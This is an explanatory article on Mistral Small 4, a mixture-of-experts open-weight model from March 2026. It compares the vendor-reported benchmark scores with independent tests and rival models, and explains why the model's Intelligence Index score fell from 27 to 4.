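# Independent tests of Mistral Small 4 against rival small models

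## What is Mistral Small 4, and what did Mistral say it could do?

Mistral Small 4 is a large language model that the French company Mistral AI released on 16 March 2026. It is an open-weight model, so anyone can download its parameters (the numbers it learned in training) and run it on their own machines. It accepts text and images and answers in text. A single request can hold up to 256,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), or about 384 A4 pages according to *Mistral Small 4*, a page by Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models.

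The model's Apache 2.0 licence permits commercial use. Customers who would rather not run the model themselves can send requests to Mistral's servers through an API, an interface that lets one program call another. Mistral AI's launch post, *Introducing Mistral Small 4* (2026), lists a price of $0.15 per million input tokens and $0.60 per million output tokens. At that price, a request with 10,000 tokens of documents and a 1,000-token answer costs about a fifth of a cent.

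Mistral previously spread these abilities across several product lines. Magistral models reasoned through hard problems, Pixtral models read images, and Devstral models worked as coding agents, which edit and run software over many steps. Small 4 was the first Mistral model to do all three jobs. It also replaced Mistral Small 3.2, a general chat model from June 2025. According to ChangeRadar's *Mistral*, a tracker of changes to AI services, Mistral scheduled Small 3.2 for retirement on 31 July 2026 and directed its users to Small 4. The tracker still listed Small 4 as active on 25 November 2026, with no successor.

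### How the model works

Small 4 is a mixture of experts. In an ordinary ("dense") language model, every token passes through all of the model's parameters. A mixture of experts splits much of each layer into many sub-networks, the experts, and sends each token through only a few of them. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) sets out the procedure for a rival model that has 128 experts and uses 4 per token, the same numbers as Small 4:

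1. The token arrives at the layer as a list of numbers.
2. A small component called the router multiplies that list by a table of learned weights and obtains one score for each of the 128 experts.
3. The router keeps the four experts with the highest scores and ignores the other 124.
4. It turns the four scores into shares that add up to one. Scores of 2, 1, 1 and 0, for example, become shares of about 53, 20, 20 and 7 percent.
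5. The four experts process the token, and the layer adds up their outputs in those proportions.

The model selects experts separately for each token at each layer. Small 4 also has one shared expert that processes every token, according to vLLM's guide to running the model, *Mistral Small 4 119B 2603*.

Because of this design, Small 4 has 119 billion parameters in total but uses only about 6.5 billion of them, or roughly 5.5 percent, for any one token. Mistral AI's *Mistral Small 4 119B A6B*, the model's technical description, and *Mistral Small 4* (2026), its documentation page, both give the 6.5 billion figure. The launch post gives 6 billion, or 8 billion with the embedding and output layers, which convert tokens into numbers and back again. The active count largely determines how much computation each token takes, while the total count determines how much memory the model needs, because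 any of the experts may be used for the next token and so all of them must be loaded.

### The two modes

Users choose between two modes with a setting called reasoning_effort, which they can change with each request. When it is set to "none", the model answers immediately, in a chat style that Mistral likens to Small 3.2. When it is set to "high", the model writes out its reasoning before it answers, at about the same length as the earlier Magistral models. The software rejects any other value. Mistral recommends setting the temperature, which controls how randomly the model picks each token, to 0.7 with reasoning and anywhere from 0 to 0.7 without it.

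The mode can greatly affect test results. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. Artificial Analysis ran the model in both modes on a common one, GPQA, which consists of difficult multiple-choice science questions. The model scored 76.9 percent with reasoning and 57.1 percent without, a gap of nearly 20 points, according to the copies of the results in Dataconomy's *Mistral Small 4 (Reasoning)* (2026) and *Mistral Small 4 (Non-reasoning)* (2026). A score for "Mistral Small 4" that does not name the mode is therefore hard to interpret.

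In *Introducing Mistral Small 4*, the developer Simon Willison (2026) reports that he tried the model through Mistral's API on launch day and could not find a way to set the reasoning effort in the documentation. He linked to new instructions for the setting on 23 March. Other early testers may have had the same problem, so first impressions from launch week may well describe the faster and weaker mode.

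### What "small" means, and who the rivals are

Mistral Small 4 has about five times as many parameters as Small 3.1 and Small 3.2, which had 24 billion each. Willison, in *Mistral-Small 3.2*, describes running Small 3.1 on a laptop from a 15-gigabyte download. Small 4 is still small compared with Mistral's largest model, which has 1 trillion parameters, 49 billion of them active. Mistral AI's *Introducing Mistral Large 4* previewed that model in October 2026.

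Artificial Analysis sorts open-weight models by total parameters, not by name. It calls models with 4 to 40 billion parameters small and those with 40 to 150 billion medium, so Small 3.2 was a small model and Small 4 is a medium one. When Artificial Analysis describes Small 4 as above or below average, it is comparing it with other medium-sized open models, whose computation per token varies with their design. It groups proprietary models, whose makers don't disclose parameter counts, by price.

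Small 4 therefore has two sets of rivals. Someone who wants to run a model on their own hardware has to find memory for all 119 billion parameters, and will compare it with open models of similar total size. In a statement of March 2026 that OKX reposted, Artificial Analysis named three:

- **gpt-oss-120b** is OpenAI's open-weight reasoning model from August 2025, with 116.8 billion parameters in total, 5.1 billion active, and no ability to read images.
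- **Qwen3.5 122B**, from the Chinese company Alibaba, has 10 billion active parameters and does read images.
- **Nemotron 3 Super**, from the chip maker Nvidia, has 120 billion parameters, 12 billion of them active, and works with text only.

Of these, gpt-oss-120b is closest to Small 4 in design. The other two use about 1.5 to 2 times as many parameters per token as Small 4, so any lead they have comes partly from more computation. The per-token parameter counts are only roughly comparable, however, because OpenAI's figure includes the output layer and Mistral's figure of 6 billion does not.

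Customers who pay by the token have no reason to care how much memory a model uses on someone else's servers, so for them the natural rivals are cheap models sold through an API. The oldest one used for comparison is GPT-4o mini, a low-cost proprietary model that OpenAI released in 2024. Mistral made the comparison itself in 2025, when it called the 24-billion-parameter Small 3 "an excellent open replacement" for GPT-4o mini, as Willison quotes in *Mistral Small 3*. Claude Haiku is Anthropic's equivalent low-cost line.

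### Mistral's launch claims

Mistral's main claim was that Small 4, in its reasoning mode, matched or surpassed gpt-oss-120b on three benchmarks while producing significantly shorter answers. The benchmarks were AA-LCR, a set of questions about long documents; LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems; and AIME 2025, a mathematics competition for American high-school students. Mistral reported a score of 0.72 on AA-LCR. It also said that the model finished requests in 40 percent less time than Small 3, or handled three times as many per second, depending on how the operator set it up.

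Mistral's charts compared Small 4 with gpt-oss-120b, Qwen3.5 122B, Claude Haiku and Qwen3-Next 80B, a smaller open model from Alibaba. VentureBeat's review of the charts at launch doesn't mention Nemotron 3 Super or GPT-4o mini. Both Qwen models beat Small 4 on LiveCodeBench in Mistral's own figures. Mistral made a narrower claim against the Qwen models, that Small 4 reached a comparable score on long documents with far less text.

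Other charts compare Small 4 with Mistral's own models. The Decoder's *Mistral's new Small 4 model punches above its weight* reproduces one in which Small 4's reasoning mode matches or beats two specialised Magistral models on four tests. VentureBeat describes another in which Small 4 comes close to the much larger Mistral Large 3, particularly on the general-knowledge test MMLU-Pro. These charts support the claim that one model can replace several, at least within Mistral's range, but they don't cover other companies' models.

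The claim about gpt-oss-120b depends on the reasoning effort at which that model was run. By OpenAI's own measurements, it scored 50.4 percent on AIME 2025 without tools at low effort, 80.0 at medium and 92.5 at high. *Model Comparison*, a page on LLM Stats, a website that collects published scores, lists Small 4 at 83.8 percent. Measured against OpenAI's numbers, Small 4 was ahead of gpt-oss-120b at medium effort but well behind it at high effort. The text of Mistral's launch post does not give the effort level at which Mistral ran gpt-oss-120b.

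### Vendor-reported scores and independent tests

All the scores in Mistral's charts are vendor-reported, meaning that the model's maker measured and published them. A test is independent when someone other than the maker runs the model, chooses the settings and grades the answers, regardless of who wrote the questions. Mistral's 0.72 on AA-LCR is therefore vendor-reported, even though Artificial Analysis created the test. A vendor-reported score is still vendor-reported when another site republishes it. The LLM Stats entry lists figures that match Mistral's charts, while the Dataconomy pages list an outside tester's measurements, although the two kinds of page look much alike.

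A model's maker and an outside tester can get different scores for it even if both test honestly. *Why benchmarking is hard*, by Epoch AI, a research group that runs its own tests, explains why. For example, testers word their prompts differently and set different temperatures. When Epoch varied both for gpt-oss-120b on the hardest part of GPQA, average scores ranged from 74 to 80 percent. That part has only 198 questions, so chance alone could produce that range. A lead of two or three points on a test of this size therefore means little.

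Differences are larger in tests of agents, where the model works through a scaffold, the software that gives it tools and feeds back the results. Epoch found that changing only the scaffold moved scores on one coding benchmark by up to 15 percent. When answers are free text, a second model often grades them, and the choice of grader can also affect the result.

The number of attempts also counts. Most testers report pass@1, the share of problems a model solves at the first try. The more generous pass@k treats a problem as solved if at least one of k tries succeeds. If c of n sampled answers to a problem are correct, the estimate is

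pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to pick b items out of a, and the fraction is the chance that all k picks are failures. A model that gets 5 of 10 answers right has a pass@1 of 50 percent and a pass@2 of about 78 percent. The two measures can even move in opposite directions: RLHF Book's *Lecture 12* points out that a higher temperature can hurt pass@1 and help pass@100. Makers also change their procedures between releases. *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem* gives the example of Anthropic, which averaged its results on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified over 5 trials for one model, 25 for the next, and then 5 again.

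According to Epoch, the largest source of variation is the company that hosts the model. Some hosts cut answers short or return errors, and one ignored the reasoning setting for gpt-oss-120b, so all three effort levels performed the same. This is less of a worry for Small 4, since Artificial Analysis and Vals AI, another testing company, both used Mistral's own API. More could go wrong for people who ran the downloaded model. Versions of the vLLM software before 0.20.0 could load Small 4 but had bugs in the code that reads its reasoning and tool calls.

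Outside testers apply one set of rules to every model. Artificial Analysis gives all models the same prompts, uses a temperature of 0.6 for reasoning models unless the maker recommends another, and generally reports pass@1. On its newest office-work benchmark, it divides the grading among judge models from three companies to limit any bias towards related models. Vals AI's *Mistral Small 4* reports a run at temperature 0.7 with high reasoning effort, as Mistral advises. Independent testers' scores still sometimes differ, as Epoch AI acknowledges of its own.

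Epoch AI provides some evidence on whether developers inflate their scores. It compared published GPQA scores for eight leading models, one from each developer, with its own runs and found no statistically significant difference for any of them. Mistral Large 2407 scored slightly higher in Epoch's run, at 51.3 percent against a published 48.6 percent, although the published figure came from a third party whose result Mistral had endorsed. GPQA is simple to run, with four options per question and no tools, so the comparison provides little evidence about scores for long documents or agent work, where the tester has many more choices to make.

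## How does it rank overall, and why did its index score fall from 27 to 4?

Artificial Analysis gave Mistral Small 4 a score of 27 on its Intelligence Index in March 2026 and 4 in November. The model hadn't changed, but Artificial Analysis had replaced most of the tests behind the score with harder ones, and rival models lost points as well. Small 4 has also fallen behind more models. It started out behind its three closest rivals, and several much smaller models have since overtaken it.

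### The launch result

The Intelligence Index combines the results of about ten tests into one score. In the launch statement that OKX reposted, Small 4 scored 27 in reasoning mode and 19 in non-reasoning mode. Mistral Small 3.2 had scored 15 and the much larger Mistral Large 3 23. Small 4's 27 matched the score of Magistral Medium 1.2, a proprietary Mistral reasoning model. The open models of similar size all scored higher, with gpt-oss-120b at 33 (high effort), Nemotron 3 Super at 36 (reasoning mode) and Qwen3.5 122B at 42 (reasoning mode).

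Dataconomy lists 26.9 for the reasoning mode and 18.6 for the other, which round to the repost's numbers. *Open-Source Speed Demon*, an article about Nemotron 3 Super, gives the same totals as the repost for the three rivals.

Artificial Analysis described the result as a 12-point improvement over Small 3.2. But Small 3.2 had no reasoning mode. Without reasoning, the new model gains only 4 points, from 15 to 19, and the other 8 come from letting it reason before it answers.

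Mistral claimed that Small 4 matched or beat gpt-oss-120b on three benchmarks. That claim can be true even though Small 4 scored six points lower on the index, because the index included only one of the three, the long-document test AA-LCR. Artificial Analysis had removed the other two, LiveCodeBench and AIME 2025, in January 2026, two months before Small 4 launched.

Nor does computation explain the gap to gpt-oss-120b, the only one of the three rivals that uses fewer parameters per token than Small 4.

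### How Artificial Analysis calculates the index

Artificial Analysis calculates its index as a weighted average of a model's test scores. Version 4.0, in use when Small 4 came out, had ten tests in four equally weighted categories: agents, coding, general abilities and scientific reasoning.

Version 5.0 also has four categories, each worth 25 percent, now called knowledge work, coding, science and general. Raschka (2026), who keeps an online gallery of language-model designs, calculated category scores of 40.6, 18.9, 13.0 and 31.7 for Mistral Large 4. Their average is 26.05, and the official total is 26.0.

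Tests of office work need an extra step, because they produce an Elo rating instead of a percentage. An Elo rating comes from comparing models' work in pairs. For AA-Briefcase, the test of this kind in version 5.0, Artificial Analysis converts the rating with the formula

score = (Elo − 500) / 2000

and sets anything below 0 to 0 and anything above 1 to 1. It fixed the scale so that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at medium effort has a rating of 1000. A model of that strength therefore gets a score of 0.25, and since AA-Briefcase has a weight of 15 percent, it adds 3.75 points to the total. A model rated 500 or lower adds nothing, however far below 500 it is.

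### Which tests changed

Artificial Analysis (2026) announced version 4.1 of its index on 16 June. It dropped IFBench, which tests how well models follow instructions, because the leading models all did so well that it no longer separated them. Harder successors replaced Terminal-Bench Hard, where models work in a command-line terminal, and τ²-Bench Telecom, a customer-service simulation. Small 4 now scored 20, according to Artificial Analysis' Spanish-language ranking of medium-sized models, *Comparación de modelos de IA medianos con pesos abiertos (40B-150B)*.

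In an August patch, Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced the models that grade three of the tests, and this change moved most totals by less than a point.

The larger changes came in September. Artificial Analysis (2026) removed GPQA Diamond, the set of hard science questions, in version 4.2 and added two tests of professional work. Version 4.3, released the same month, introduced a harder version of Terminal-Bench and a new test of office automation. Small 4 scored 11 on version 4.3.2, which was current from late September into October. Version 5.0 was released on 27 October, and in November the model's score was 4.

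The table gives each test's weight in percent. Artificial Analysis lists the weights in its June announcement, its post on version 4.3 and its methodology.

| Test | What the model has to do | v4.1 | v4.3 | v5.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval-AA | Produce office documents | 20 | 10 | – |
| AA-Briefcase | Work on business projects with thousands of files | – | 15 | 15 |
| τ³-Bench Banking | Serve simulated bank customers | 14 | – | – |
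| AutomationBench-AA | Carry out tasks across business apps | – | 5 | 5 |
| Terminal-Bench | Complete tasks in a terminal | 16 | 10 | 10 |
| SciCode | Write scientific programs | 8 | 10 | – |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | Change code in open-source projects | – | – | 15 |
| GPQA Diamond | Answer multiple-choice science questions | 6 | – | – |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Answer expert questions (a selection of 1,000 in v5.0) | 12 | 10 | 10 |
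| CritPt | Solve research-level physics problems (a harder subset in v5.0) | 6 | 10 | 10 |
| Terminal-Bench-Science | Do scientific research tasks in a terminal | – | – | 15 |
| AA-LCR | Answer questions about long documents | 6 | 5 | – |
| GDP.pdf | Answer questions about long professional PDFs | – | 10 | 5 |
| AA-Omniscience | Recall facts without inventing any | 12 | 15 | 15 |
| **Small 4's total (reasoning)** | | **20** | **11** | **4** |

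### Why Small 4 lost so many points

Artificial Analysis removed the tests on which Small 4 did best. Dataconomy copied seven of the model's scores in April, and the five highest, between 38 and 77 percent, were on GPQA, IFBench, AA-LCR, τ²-Bench Telecom and SciCode. None of these tests is in version 5.0 of the index. The model scored below 20 percent on the other two, Terminal-Bench Hard and Humanity's Last Exam, and both have successors in the current index.

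By a rough calculation, three tests that Artificial Analysis later removed supplied just over half of Small 4's 20 points in version 4.1. GPQA supplied about 4.6 points (a score of 76.9 at a weight of 6 percent), SciCode about 3.0 and AA-LCR about 2.7. In version 4.3, SciCode and AA-LCR still supplied about 6 of the model's 11 points. Without them, it would have scored about 5, close to the 4 it later received. These are estimates, because Artificial Analysis corrected the grading of both tests in September.

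The new tests also have stricter scoring rules. On GDP.pdf, a model gets credit for a task only if its answer meets every criterion. On AutomationBench-AA, a single forbidden action reduces the score for a task to zero. A weaker model that gets most of a task right may therefore get no credit for it. Even GPT-6 Astra, which led GDP.pdf in September, scored only 33.2 percent on that test.

Strong models have therefore lost a smaller share of their points. Claude Fable 5, which led version 4.1 with 60 points, scored 50 on version 4.3. Small 4 fell from 20 to 11 over roughly the same period. Between versions 4.3.2 and 5.0, Mistral Large 4 lost about a third of its points, falling from 38 to 26, while Small 4 lost nearly two thirds.

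Drops like these had happened before. The blogger datamager, who reconstructed old versions of the leaderboard from web archives, found that one version change changed scores by about 30 percent on average and by up to 50 percent. The leaderboard's top score fell from 69 in August 2025 to 61 about a year later, even though the best models had improved.

Artificial Analysis says it also changed the index to make it harder to game. If a test is public, its questions can end up in a model's training data. Tests with private questions or answers made up 20 percent of the index's weight in version 4.1, 40 percent in version 4.2, 45 percent in version 4.3 and more than half in version 5.0. There is no evidence that Small 4 had benefited from public questions, and the removal of the tests it did best on is enough to explain most of the fall.

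### What can be compared across versions

The raw number cannot. A score of 27 in March and a score of 4 in November are results from two different exams. The order of the same models, each tested on the same version, is more informative:

| Model | v4.0 (March) | v4.1 (summer) | v4.3.2 (autumn) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 122B | 42 | 32 | 16 |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 36 | 25 | – |
| gpt-oss-120b | 33 | 24 | 12 |
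| Mistral Small 4 | 27 | 20 | 11 |

Small 4 lost 59 percent of its points between March and autumn, less than Qwen3.5 122B and gpt-oss-120b, which each lost more than 60 percent. The models' order did not change. All figures are for reasoning mode, and the autumn figures come from a Japanese-language ranking by Artificial Analysis, *中規模オープンウェイトAIモデルの比較(40B~150B)*.

The gap in points is less reliable because the whole scale has shrunk. Small 4 was 15 points behind Qwen3.5 122B in March and 5 behind in autumn, but it had about two thirds of that model's score both times. It seems to have moved closer to gpt-oss-120b, from 82 percent of that model's score to 92 percent, though rounding could account for much of the change. Rounded scores of 11 and 12 could be 10.5 and 12.4, or they could be nearly identical.

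The choice of tests can change even the order of two models. Qwen3.5 122B scored higher with reasoning than without in the summer (32 to 28), but lower in autumn (16 to 18). Small 4's reasoning mode stayed ahead of its non-reasoning mode, with 11 points against an estimated 9.

Artificial Analysis also compares Small 4 with the median score of medium-sized open models. In autumn the median was 8, and Artificial Analysis said Small 4 was well above average. In November the median was 4, and it called the model "below average". Small 4's score and the median both round to 4, so the model must be less than a point below the median.

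Comparing Small 4 with the median over time is fair only if the group of models stays the same, and it did not. Four new models took the first four places in the class between summer and autumn. Nemotron 3 Super, which had been five points ahead of Small 4, is missing from the autumn ranking, probably because Nvidia had released a successor. Version 5.0 changed the group again, since Artificial Analysis did not retest every older model. On 2 November, only 15 of the 87 models in Raschka's gallery that have a page at Artificial Analysis had a total score on the new version. Small 4's non-reasoning mode also lacks one. If the retested models are mostly recent, Small 4 is now being compared with stronger models, which would explain part of its fall from above average to below average.

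Artificial Analysis has since introduced a second score for comparisons over time, the Progress Index. It uses item response theory, a method that exam boards use to keep results comparable from year to year. In a common form of the theory, the chance that a model with ability θ solves a problem is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where b is the difficulty of the problem and a is how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones. If θ equals b, the chance is 50 percent. When a harder test arrives and every model does badly on it, the method assigns the test a higher b and leaves the models' abilities about where they were.

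In the latest ranking of medium-sized models by this measure, Artificial Analysis' *中型开放权重 AI 模型比较(40B-150B)*, Qwen3.5 122B has 261 points with reasoning and gpt-oss-120b has 240. Small 4 is not among the twelve entries, the lowest of which has 225. The list includes Qwen3 Next 80B, which Small 4 beat 20 to 17 in the summer, so Small 4 either has no rating on this scale yet or has fallen behind a model it used to lead.

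### The Vals Index

Vals AI also ranked Small 4 low, at 34th out of 35 on its composite Vals Index as of May 2026. The model scored 29.07 percent, plus or minus 1.60, with high reasoning effort. If that margin is one standard error, as is common, the true score is probably between about 26 and 32 percent.

Vals AI and Artificial Analysis ranked Small 4 against different sets of models, so its second-to-last place at Vals AI is not necessarily worse than the results Artificial Analysis reported in the spring. Vals AI ranks proprietary and open models together and offers a separate ranking for the open ones. The combined list compares Small 4 with much larger models from the leading labs, and a model can rank near the bottom of such a list and still be ordinary for its size. Vyas, who combines the results of several leaderboards, notes that Vals AI also adds and removes models and revises scores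 when it reruns its tests.

The 29 percent here and the 27 on the Intelligence Index come from different sets of tests, so their similarity is a coincidence.

### Newer rivals

Smaller models began to overtake Small 4 within weeks. Google's Gemma 4 31B has about a quarter as many parameters as Small 4. By the end of April, it and Nemotron 3 Super were the two best open models from outside China, according to Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026). The table compares later models with Small 4 on the same version of the index or one that differs only slightly.

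| Model | Maker | Total parameters | Version | Score | Small 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | Google | 31 billion | 4.0 | 39 | 27 |
| North Mini Code | Cohere | 30 billion | 4.0 | 27.6 | 26.9 |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | Mistral | 128 billion | 4.1 | 30 | 20 |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | Nvidia | 31.6 billion | 4.1.1 | 24 | about 20 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | Alibaba | 27 billion | 4.1.1 | 52 | about 20 |
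| Nemotron 3.5 Super VL | Nvidia | 120 billion | 4.3.2 | 26 | 11 |
| Ling-3.0-flash-VL | InclusionAI | 124 billion | 4.3.2 | 25 | 11 |
| MiniCPM5-15B | OpenBMB | 15 billion | 5.0.1 | 11 | 4 |

Gemma's score comes from Artificial Analysis' *Nemotron 3 Ultra launch announced* (2026), and Nemotron 3.5 Lightning's comes from a post by Artificial Analysis (2026) comparing that model with gpt-oss-120b.

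Qwen 3.8 27B has the largest lead over Small 4. Willison (2026) called it "a truly astonishing model" in August, when it matched OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and came within a point of an open model with 753 billion parameters. Someone choosing a model to run on their own hardware could use Qwen and get more than twice Small 4's score with less than a quarter of the parameters.

Ling-3.0-flash-VL is the closest rival to Small 4 in design, and it scored more than twice as high. It has 124 billion parameters, 5.5 billion of them active, while Small 4 has 119 billion, with 6.5 billion active. The two models need similar memory and computation per token, so the difference in score must come from how the companies designed and trained them. Ling-3.2-air, a newer model with the same parameter counts as Ling-3.0-flash-VL, now leads the class on the Progress Index with 307 points.

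MiniCPM5-15B is even smaller, with 2.5 billion active parameters. In December, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that it had the highest score of any open model with fewer than 4 billion active parameters. It scored 11 to Mistral Small 4's 4, both on the current version of the index, so the scores are directly comparable.

API customers have stronger options too. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 at maximum effort and Meta's Muse Ember both scored 36 in November.

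Mistral's later models also score higher, but they are larger. Mistral Medium 3.5 was 10 points ahead of Small 4 in the summer and 3 points ahead in autumn. It is a dense model, so it uses about 20 times as many parameters per token as Small 4. Small 4 beat Devstral 2, Mistral's older coding model with 125 billion parameters, by 20 to 19 in the summer. This fits Mistral's claim that Small 4 could replace its specialised models.

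Mistral Large 4, which has 1 trillion parameters, scored 38 on the index in early October, when Small 4 scored 11. Downing (2026), in *Mistral’s new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests*, reported that this score made Large 4 the best model from outside the United States and China, though it trailed Chinese open models from Xiaomi, Z.ai, Moonshot and DeepSeek. On version 5.0 of the index, Large 4 scores 26 and Small 4 scores 4.

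## How well does it reason?

In reasoning mode, Mistral Small 4 correctly answers about three quarters of the science questions in GPQA Diamond, but fewer than a tenth of those in Humanity's Last Exam. An outside tester who compared it with Qwen3.5 122B and Nemotron 3 Super found it the weakest of the three overall. On AA-LCR, which tests reasoning over long documents, Mistral reported a score of 72 percent, but Artificial Analysis measured only 44.7 percent.

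Artificial Analysis shows its results for individual tests as charts, and these numbers come from websites that copy its data. Dataconomy lists 76.9 percent on GPQA Diamond, 9.5 on Humanity's Last Exam and 48.2 on IFBench, all in reasoning mode, as of 10 April 2026. Design for Online's *Mistral: Mistral Small 4*, a page from May, has the same figures. A typing error is therefore unlikely, though both sites would repeat any mistake in the source data.

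### GPQA Diamond

GPQA Diamond consists of 198 questions in biology, physics and chemistry, chosen from a set of 448 because both experts who tried them got them right and most non-experts got them wrong. According to Artificial Analysis' *AA-LCR v1.1*, a page that also describes the company's other tests, people with PhDs score 65 percent on GPQA, while skilled non-experts score 34 percent even with web access.

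Artificial Analysis asks the model to finish with a line such as "Answer: B", and a program searches the response for that line, so no second model has to judge the answer. If the program finds several such lines, it takes the last one, so a model can correct an earlier answer.

Guessing raises the scores on a test like this. If a model can solve a share k of the questions and picks at random among four options on the rest, its expected score is

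score = k + (1 − k) / 4

Small 4's score of 76.9 percent then corresponds to a k of about 69 percent, and its 57.1 percent in non-reasoning mode corresponds to about 43 percent. With 198 questions, the 76.9 percent score has a margin of error of about 6 points.

The nearest outside measurement of gpt-oss-120b on GPQA Diamond is Epoch AI's range of 74 to 80 percent, which includes Small 4's score from Artificial Analysis. The two organizations use different procedures, so this suggests only that the models are close on this benchmark.

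### Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam is a set of 2,500 expert questions in mathematics, the humanities and the natural sciences, which the Center for AI Safety developed with Scale AI. Artificial Analysis used the 2,158 questions that need no image. Some are multiple-choice, while others require an exact answer, such as a number or a name. The model has to give an explanation, an answer and its confidence in that answer. A second model compares the answer with the official one and allows a small margin of error in numerical answers. Until August 2026, the second model was OpenAI's GPT-4o.

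A score of 9.5 percent means that Small 4 got roughly 205 questions right. The score is low partly because candidate questions were tested on leading models of the time, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the results were used to choose hard ones. Artificial Analysis therefore discourages comparisons between those older models and newer ones. The warning does not apply to Small 4, which came out long after the questions were chosen.

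Version 5.0 of the Intelligence Index instead uses HLE-Diamond, a cleaned-up selection of 1,000 questions, 272 of which come with an image. Artificial Analysis gives models that can't read images only the text of those 272 questions, but still grades them on all 1,000. This favours Small 4 over gpt-oss-120b and Nemotron 3 Super, whatever their reasoning ability. Scores on the old and new versions are not comparable.

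### IFBench

IFBench measures whether a model does exactly what the user asked. Its 294 prompts contain 58 kinds of constraints, involving things like counting, formatting and rearranging sentences. A prompt might ask for a summary in which every sentence has the same number of words. A program can check these constraints, so the result doesn't depend on a judge model.

Artificial Analysis runs every prompt five times and averages the results. It uses the lenient version of the scoring program, which also checks the response without its first or last line and without asterisks, so a response that opens with "Here is your summary" can still pass.

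Small 4 scored 48.2 percent on IFBench, so it failed slightly more than half the time even under lenient scoring. IFBench uses constraints chosen to differ from the ones that models usually train on. The model probably does better on ordinary requests, such as a list of five items.

### AIME 2025

AIME stands for American Invitational Mathematics Examination. The 2025 benchmark consists of the 30 problems from that year's two exams. Every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so guessing hardly helps.

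*Kimi K2.5 vs Mistral Small 4* (LLM Stats, 2026) lists Small 4's score on this test as 83.8 percent, a figure that comes from Mistral. That is about 25.1 problems out of 30, so it must be an average over several runs. By OpenAI's figures for gpt-oss-120b, Small 4 solves about one more problem than that model does at medium effort, and between two and three fewer than it does at high effort.

Artificial Analysis has retired the AIME test, and the results that Dataconomy copied include no AIME score for Small 4. But an older result makes Mistral's number plausible. Design for Online's *Magistral Small 1.2* copies a score of 80.3 percent that Artificial Analysis measured for one of Mistral's earlier reasoning models. Small 4 beats that model on every other test in this section, so one would expect it to score a few points higher on AIME. The problems had been public for about a year when Small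 4 came out, so some may have been in its training data.

### Qwen3.5 122B and Nemotron 3 Super

Artificial Analysis's launch announcement gave total scores for the three rivals but did not break them down into reasoning tests. *The Fastest and Cheapest 120B LLM?* (Marie, 2026) compares Small 4 directly with two of them, Qwen3.5 122B and Nemotron 3 Super, but not with gpt-oss-120b. Marie ran the models on Nvidia B200 processors that the cloud company Verda provided as a sponsor.

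With reasoning switched on, Small 4 trailed Qwen3.5 122B and Nemotron 3 Super overall, and its only good results were in coding. Qwen was slightly stronger on multiple-choice tests such as GPQA, while Nemotron did better on IFBench and IFEval, which test how well a model follows instructions. Small 4 also came last of the three on the Intelligence Index.

Marie tested compressed copies of the models in NVFP4, a format that stores many of the parameters in 4 bits instead of 16. This shrinks Small 4 from 242 to 70.8 gigabytes, but it can reduce accuracy, perhaps by different amounts for the three models. Nvidia had used NVFP4 for part of Nemotron's training, so Nemotron was better prepared for it. Mistral made its own compressed version of Small 4, but for Qwen3.5 122B, Marie had to choose one made by a member of the public. Marie found that Qwen was the most accurate of the three on average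 before compression and was about level with Nemotron afterwards. The results are therefore most useful to someone who plans to run the compressed models, and less reliable as a ranking of the originals.

On GPQA Diamond, Small 4 and Qwen tended to stop reasoning at around 32,000 tokens, while Nemotron could use about 120,000.

### AA-LCR: 0.72 or 44.7 percent?

Artificial Analysis (2025) created AA-LCR, short for Long Context Reasoning, to test whether a model can combine information from several long documents. It has 100 questions, each with a set of documents averaging about 100,000 tokens. Sixty-three of the questions are about company documents, and the others use material such as government consultations, contracts and academic papers. A typical task is to compare a financial measure across several companies' reports, so no single document contains the answer.

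More than a dozen undergraduates helped to write and check the questions. Individual testers usually got 40 to 60 percent right at the first attempt, and at least one person solved each question. A score of 44.7 percent would put Small 4 within that human range, while 72 percent would put it well above the range and ahead of OpenAI's o3, which led the first results in August 2025 with 69.3 percent.

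Mistral AI reports that Small 4 scored 0.72 on AA-LCR. LLM Stats' *AA-LCR* lists 0.712, which rounds to 0.71, and ranks Small 4 first among 13 models. The models' makers reported all 13 scores, and LLM Stats has verified none of them. One reason to doubt the ranking is that second place goes to Kimi K2.5, a model with 1 trillion parameters that beats Small 4 by 12 points on AIME 2025. LLM Stats also lists 71.2 percent for Small 4 on GPQA, so one of its two entries could be a copying error. The 0.72 in Mistral's own post does not depend on either entry.

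Chance can't explain the gap. The standard error of a score p on n questions is

√(p(1 − p) / n)

The standard error of a 44.7 percent score on 100 questions is about 5 points. The two results are 27 points apart, about four times the standard error of their difference. If both testers used the same questions, as the test's name implies, chance plays an even smaller role.

The mode cannot explain the difference either. Mistral says it used reasoning, and Dataconomy labels the 44.7 percent as a reasoning result and lists 21.3 percent without reasoning. Temperature is also unlikely to matter much, since Artificial Analysis uses the developer's recommended setting where there is one.

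Artificial Analysis released version 1.1 of the test in September 2026. It corrected 16 of the 100 official answers and added a system prompt (standing instructions to the model) to clarify the grading instructions. Both Small 4 results predate this version, but the errors were already in the test in March. If Mistral had corrected them itself, its score could have risen by up to 16 points, which would still leave a gap of at least 11 points. Mistral could also have written clearer instructions of its own.

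AA-LCR answers are free text, and a second model judges whether each one is consistent with the official answer. Artificial Analysis originally used Alibaba's Qwen3 235B for this (Artificial Analysis, 2025) and did not replace it until August 2026. One online commenter wrote at launch that Mistral had used OpenAI's GPT-4.1, but this is unconfirmed. Mistral AI does not name a judge in the text of its model card or in its launch post. In the copy of the card on Nvidia's website, the entries for Mistral AI's evaluation data and its labelling all read "Undisclosed".

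Mistral's grader would have to be remarkably lenient to produce this gap by itself, accepting half of the roughly 55 answers out of 100 that Artificial Analysis rejected from Small 4. When Artificial Analysis replaced its graders in August, most models' index totals moved by less than a point. A 27-point change on AA-LCR, which had a weight of 6 percent at the time, would alone have moved a total by 1.6 points. Changes on the two other regraded tests could have offset this, but are unlikely to have done so for most models.

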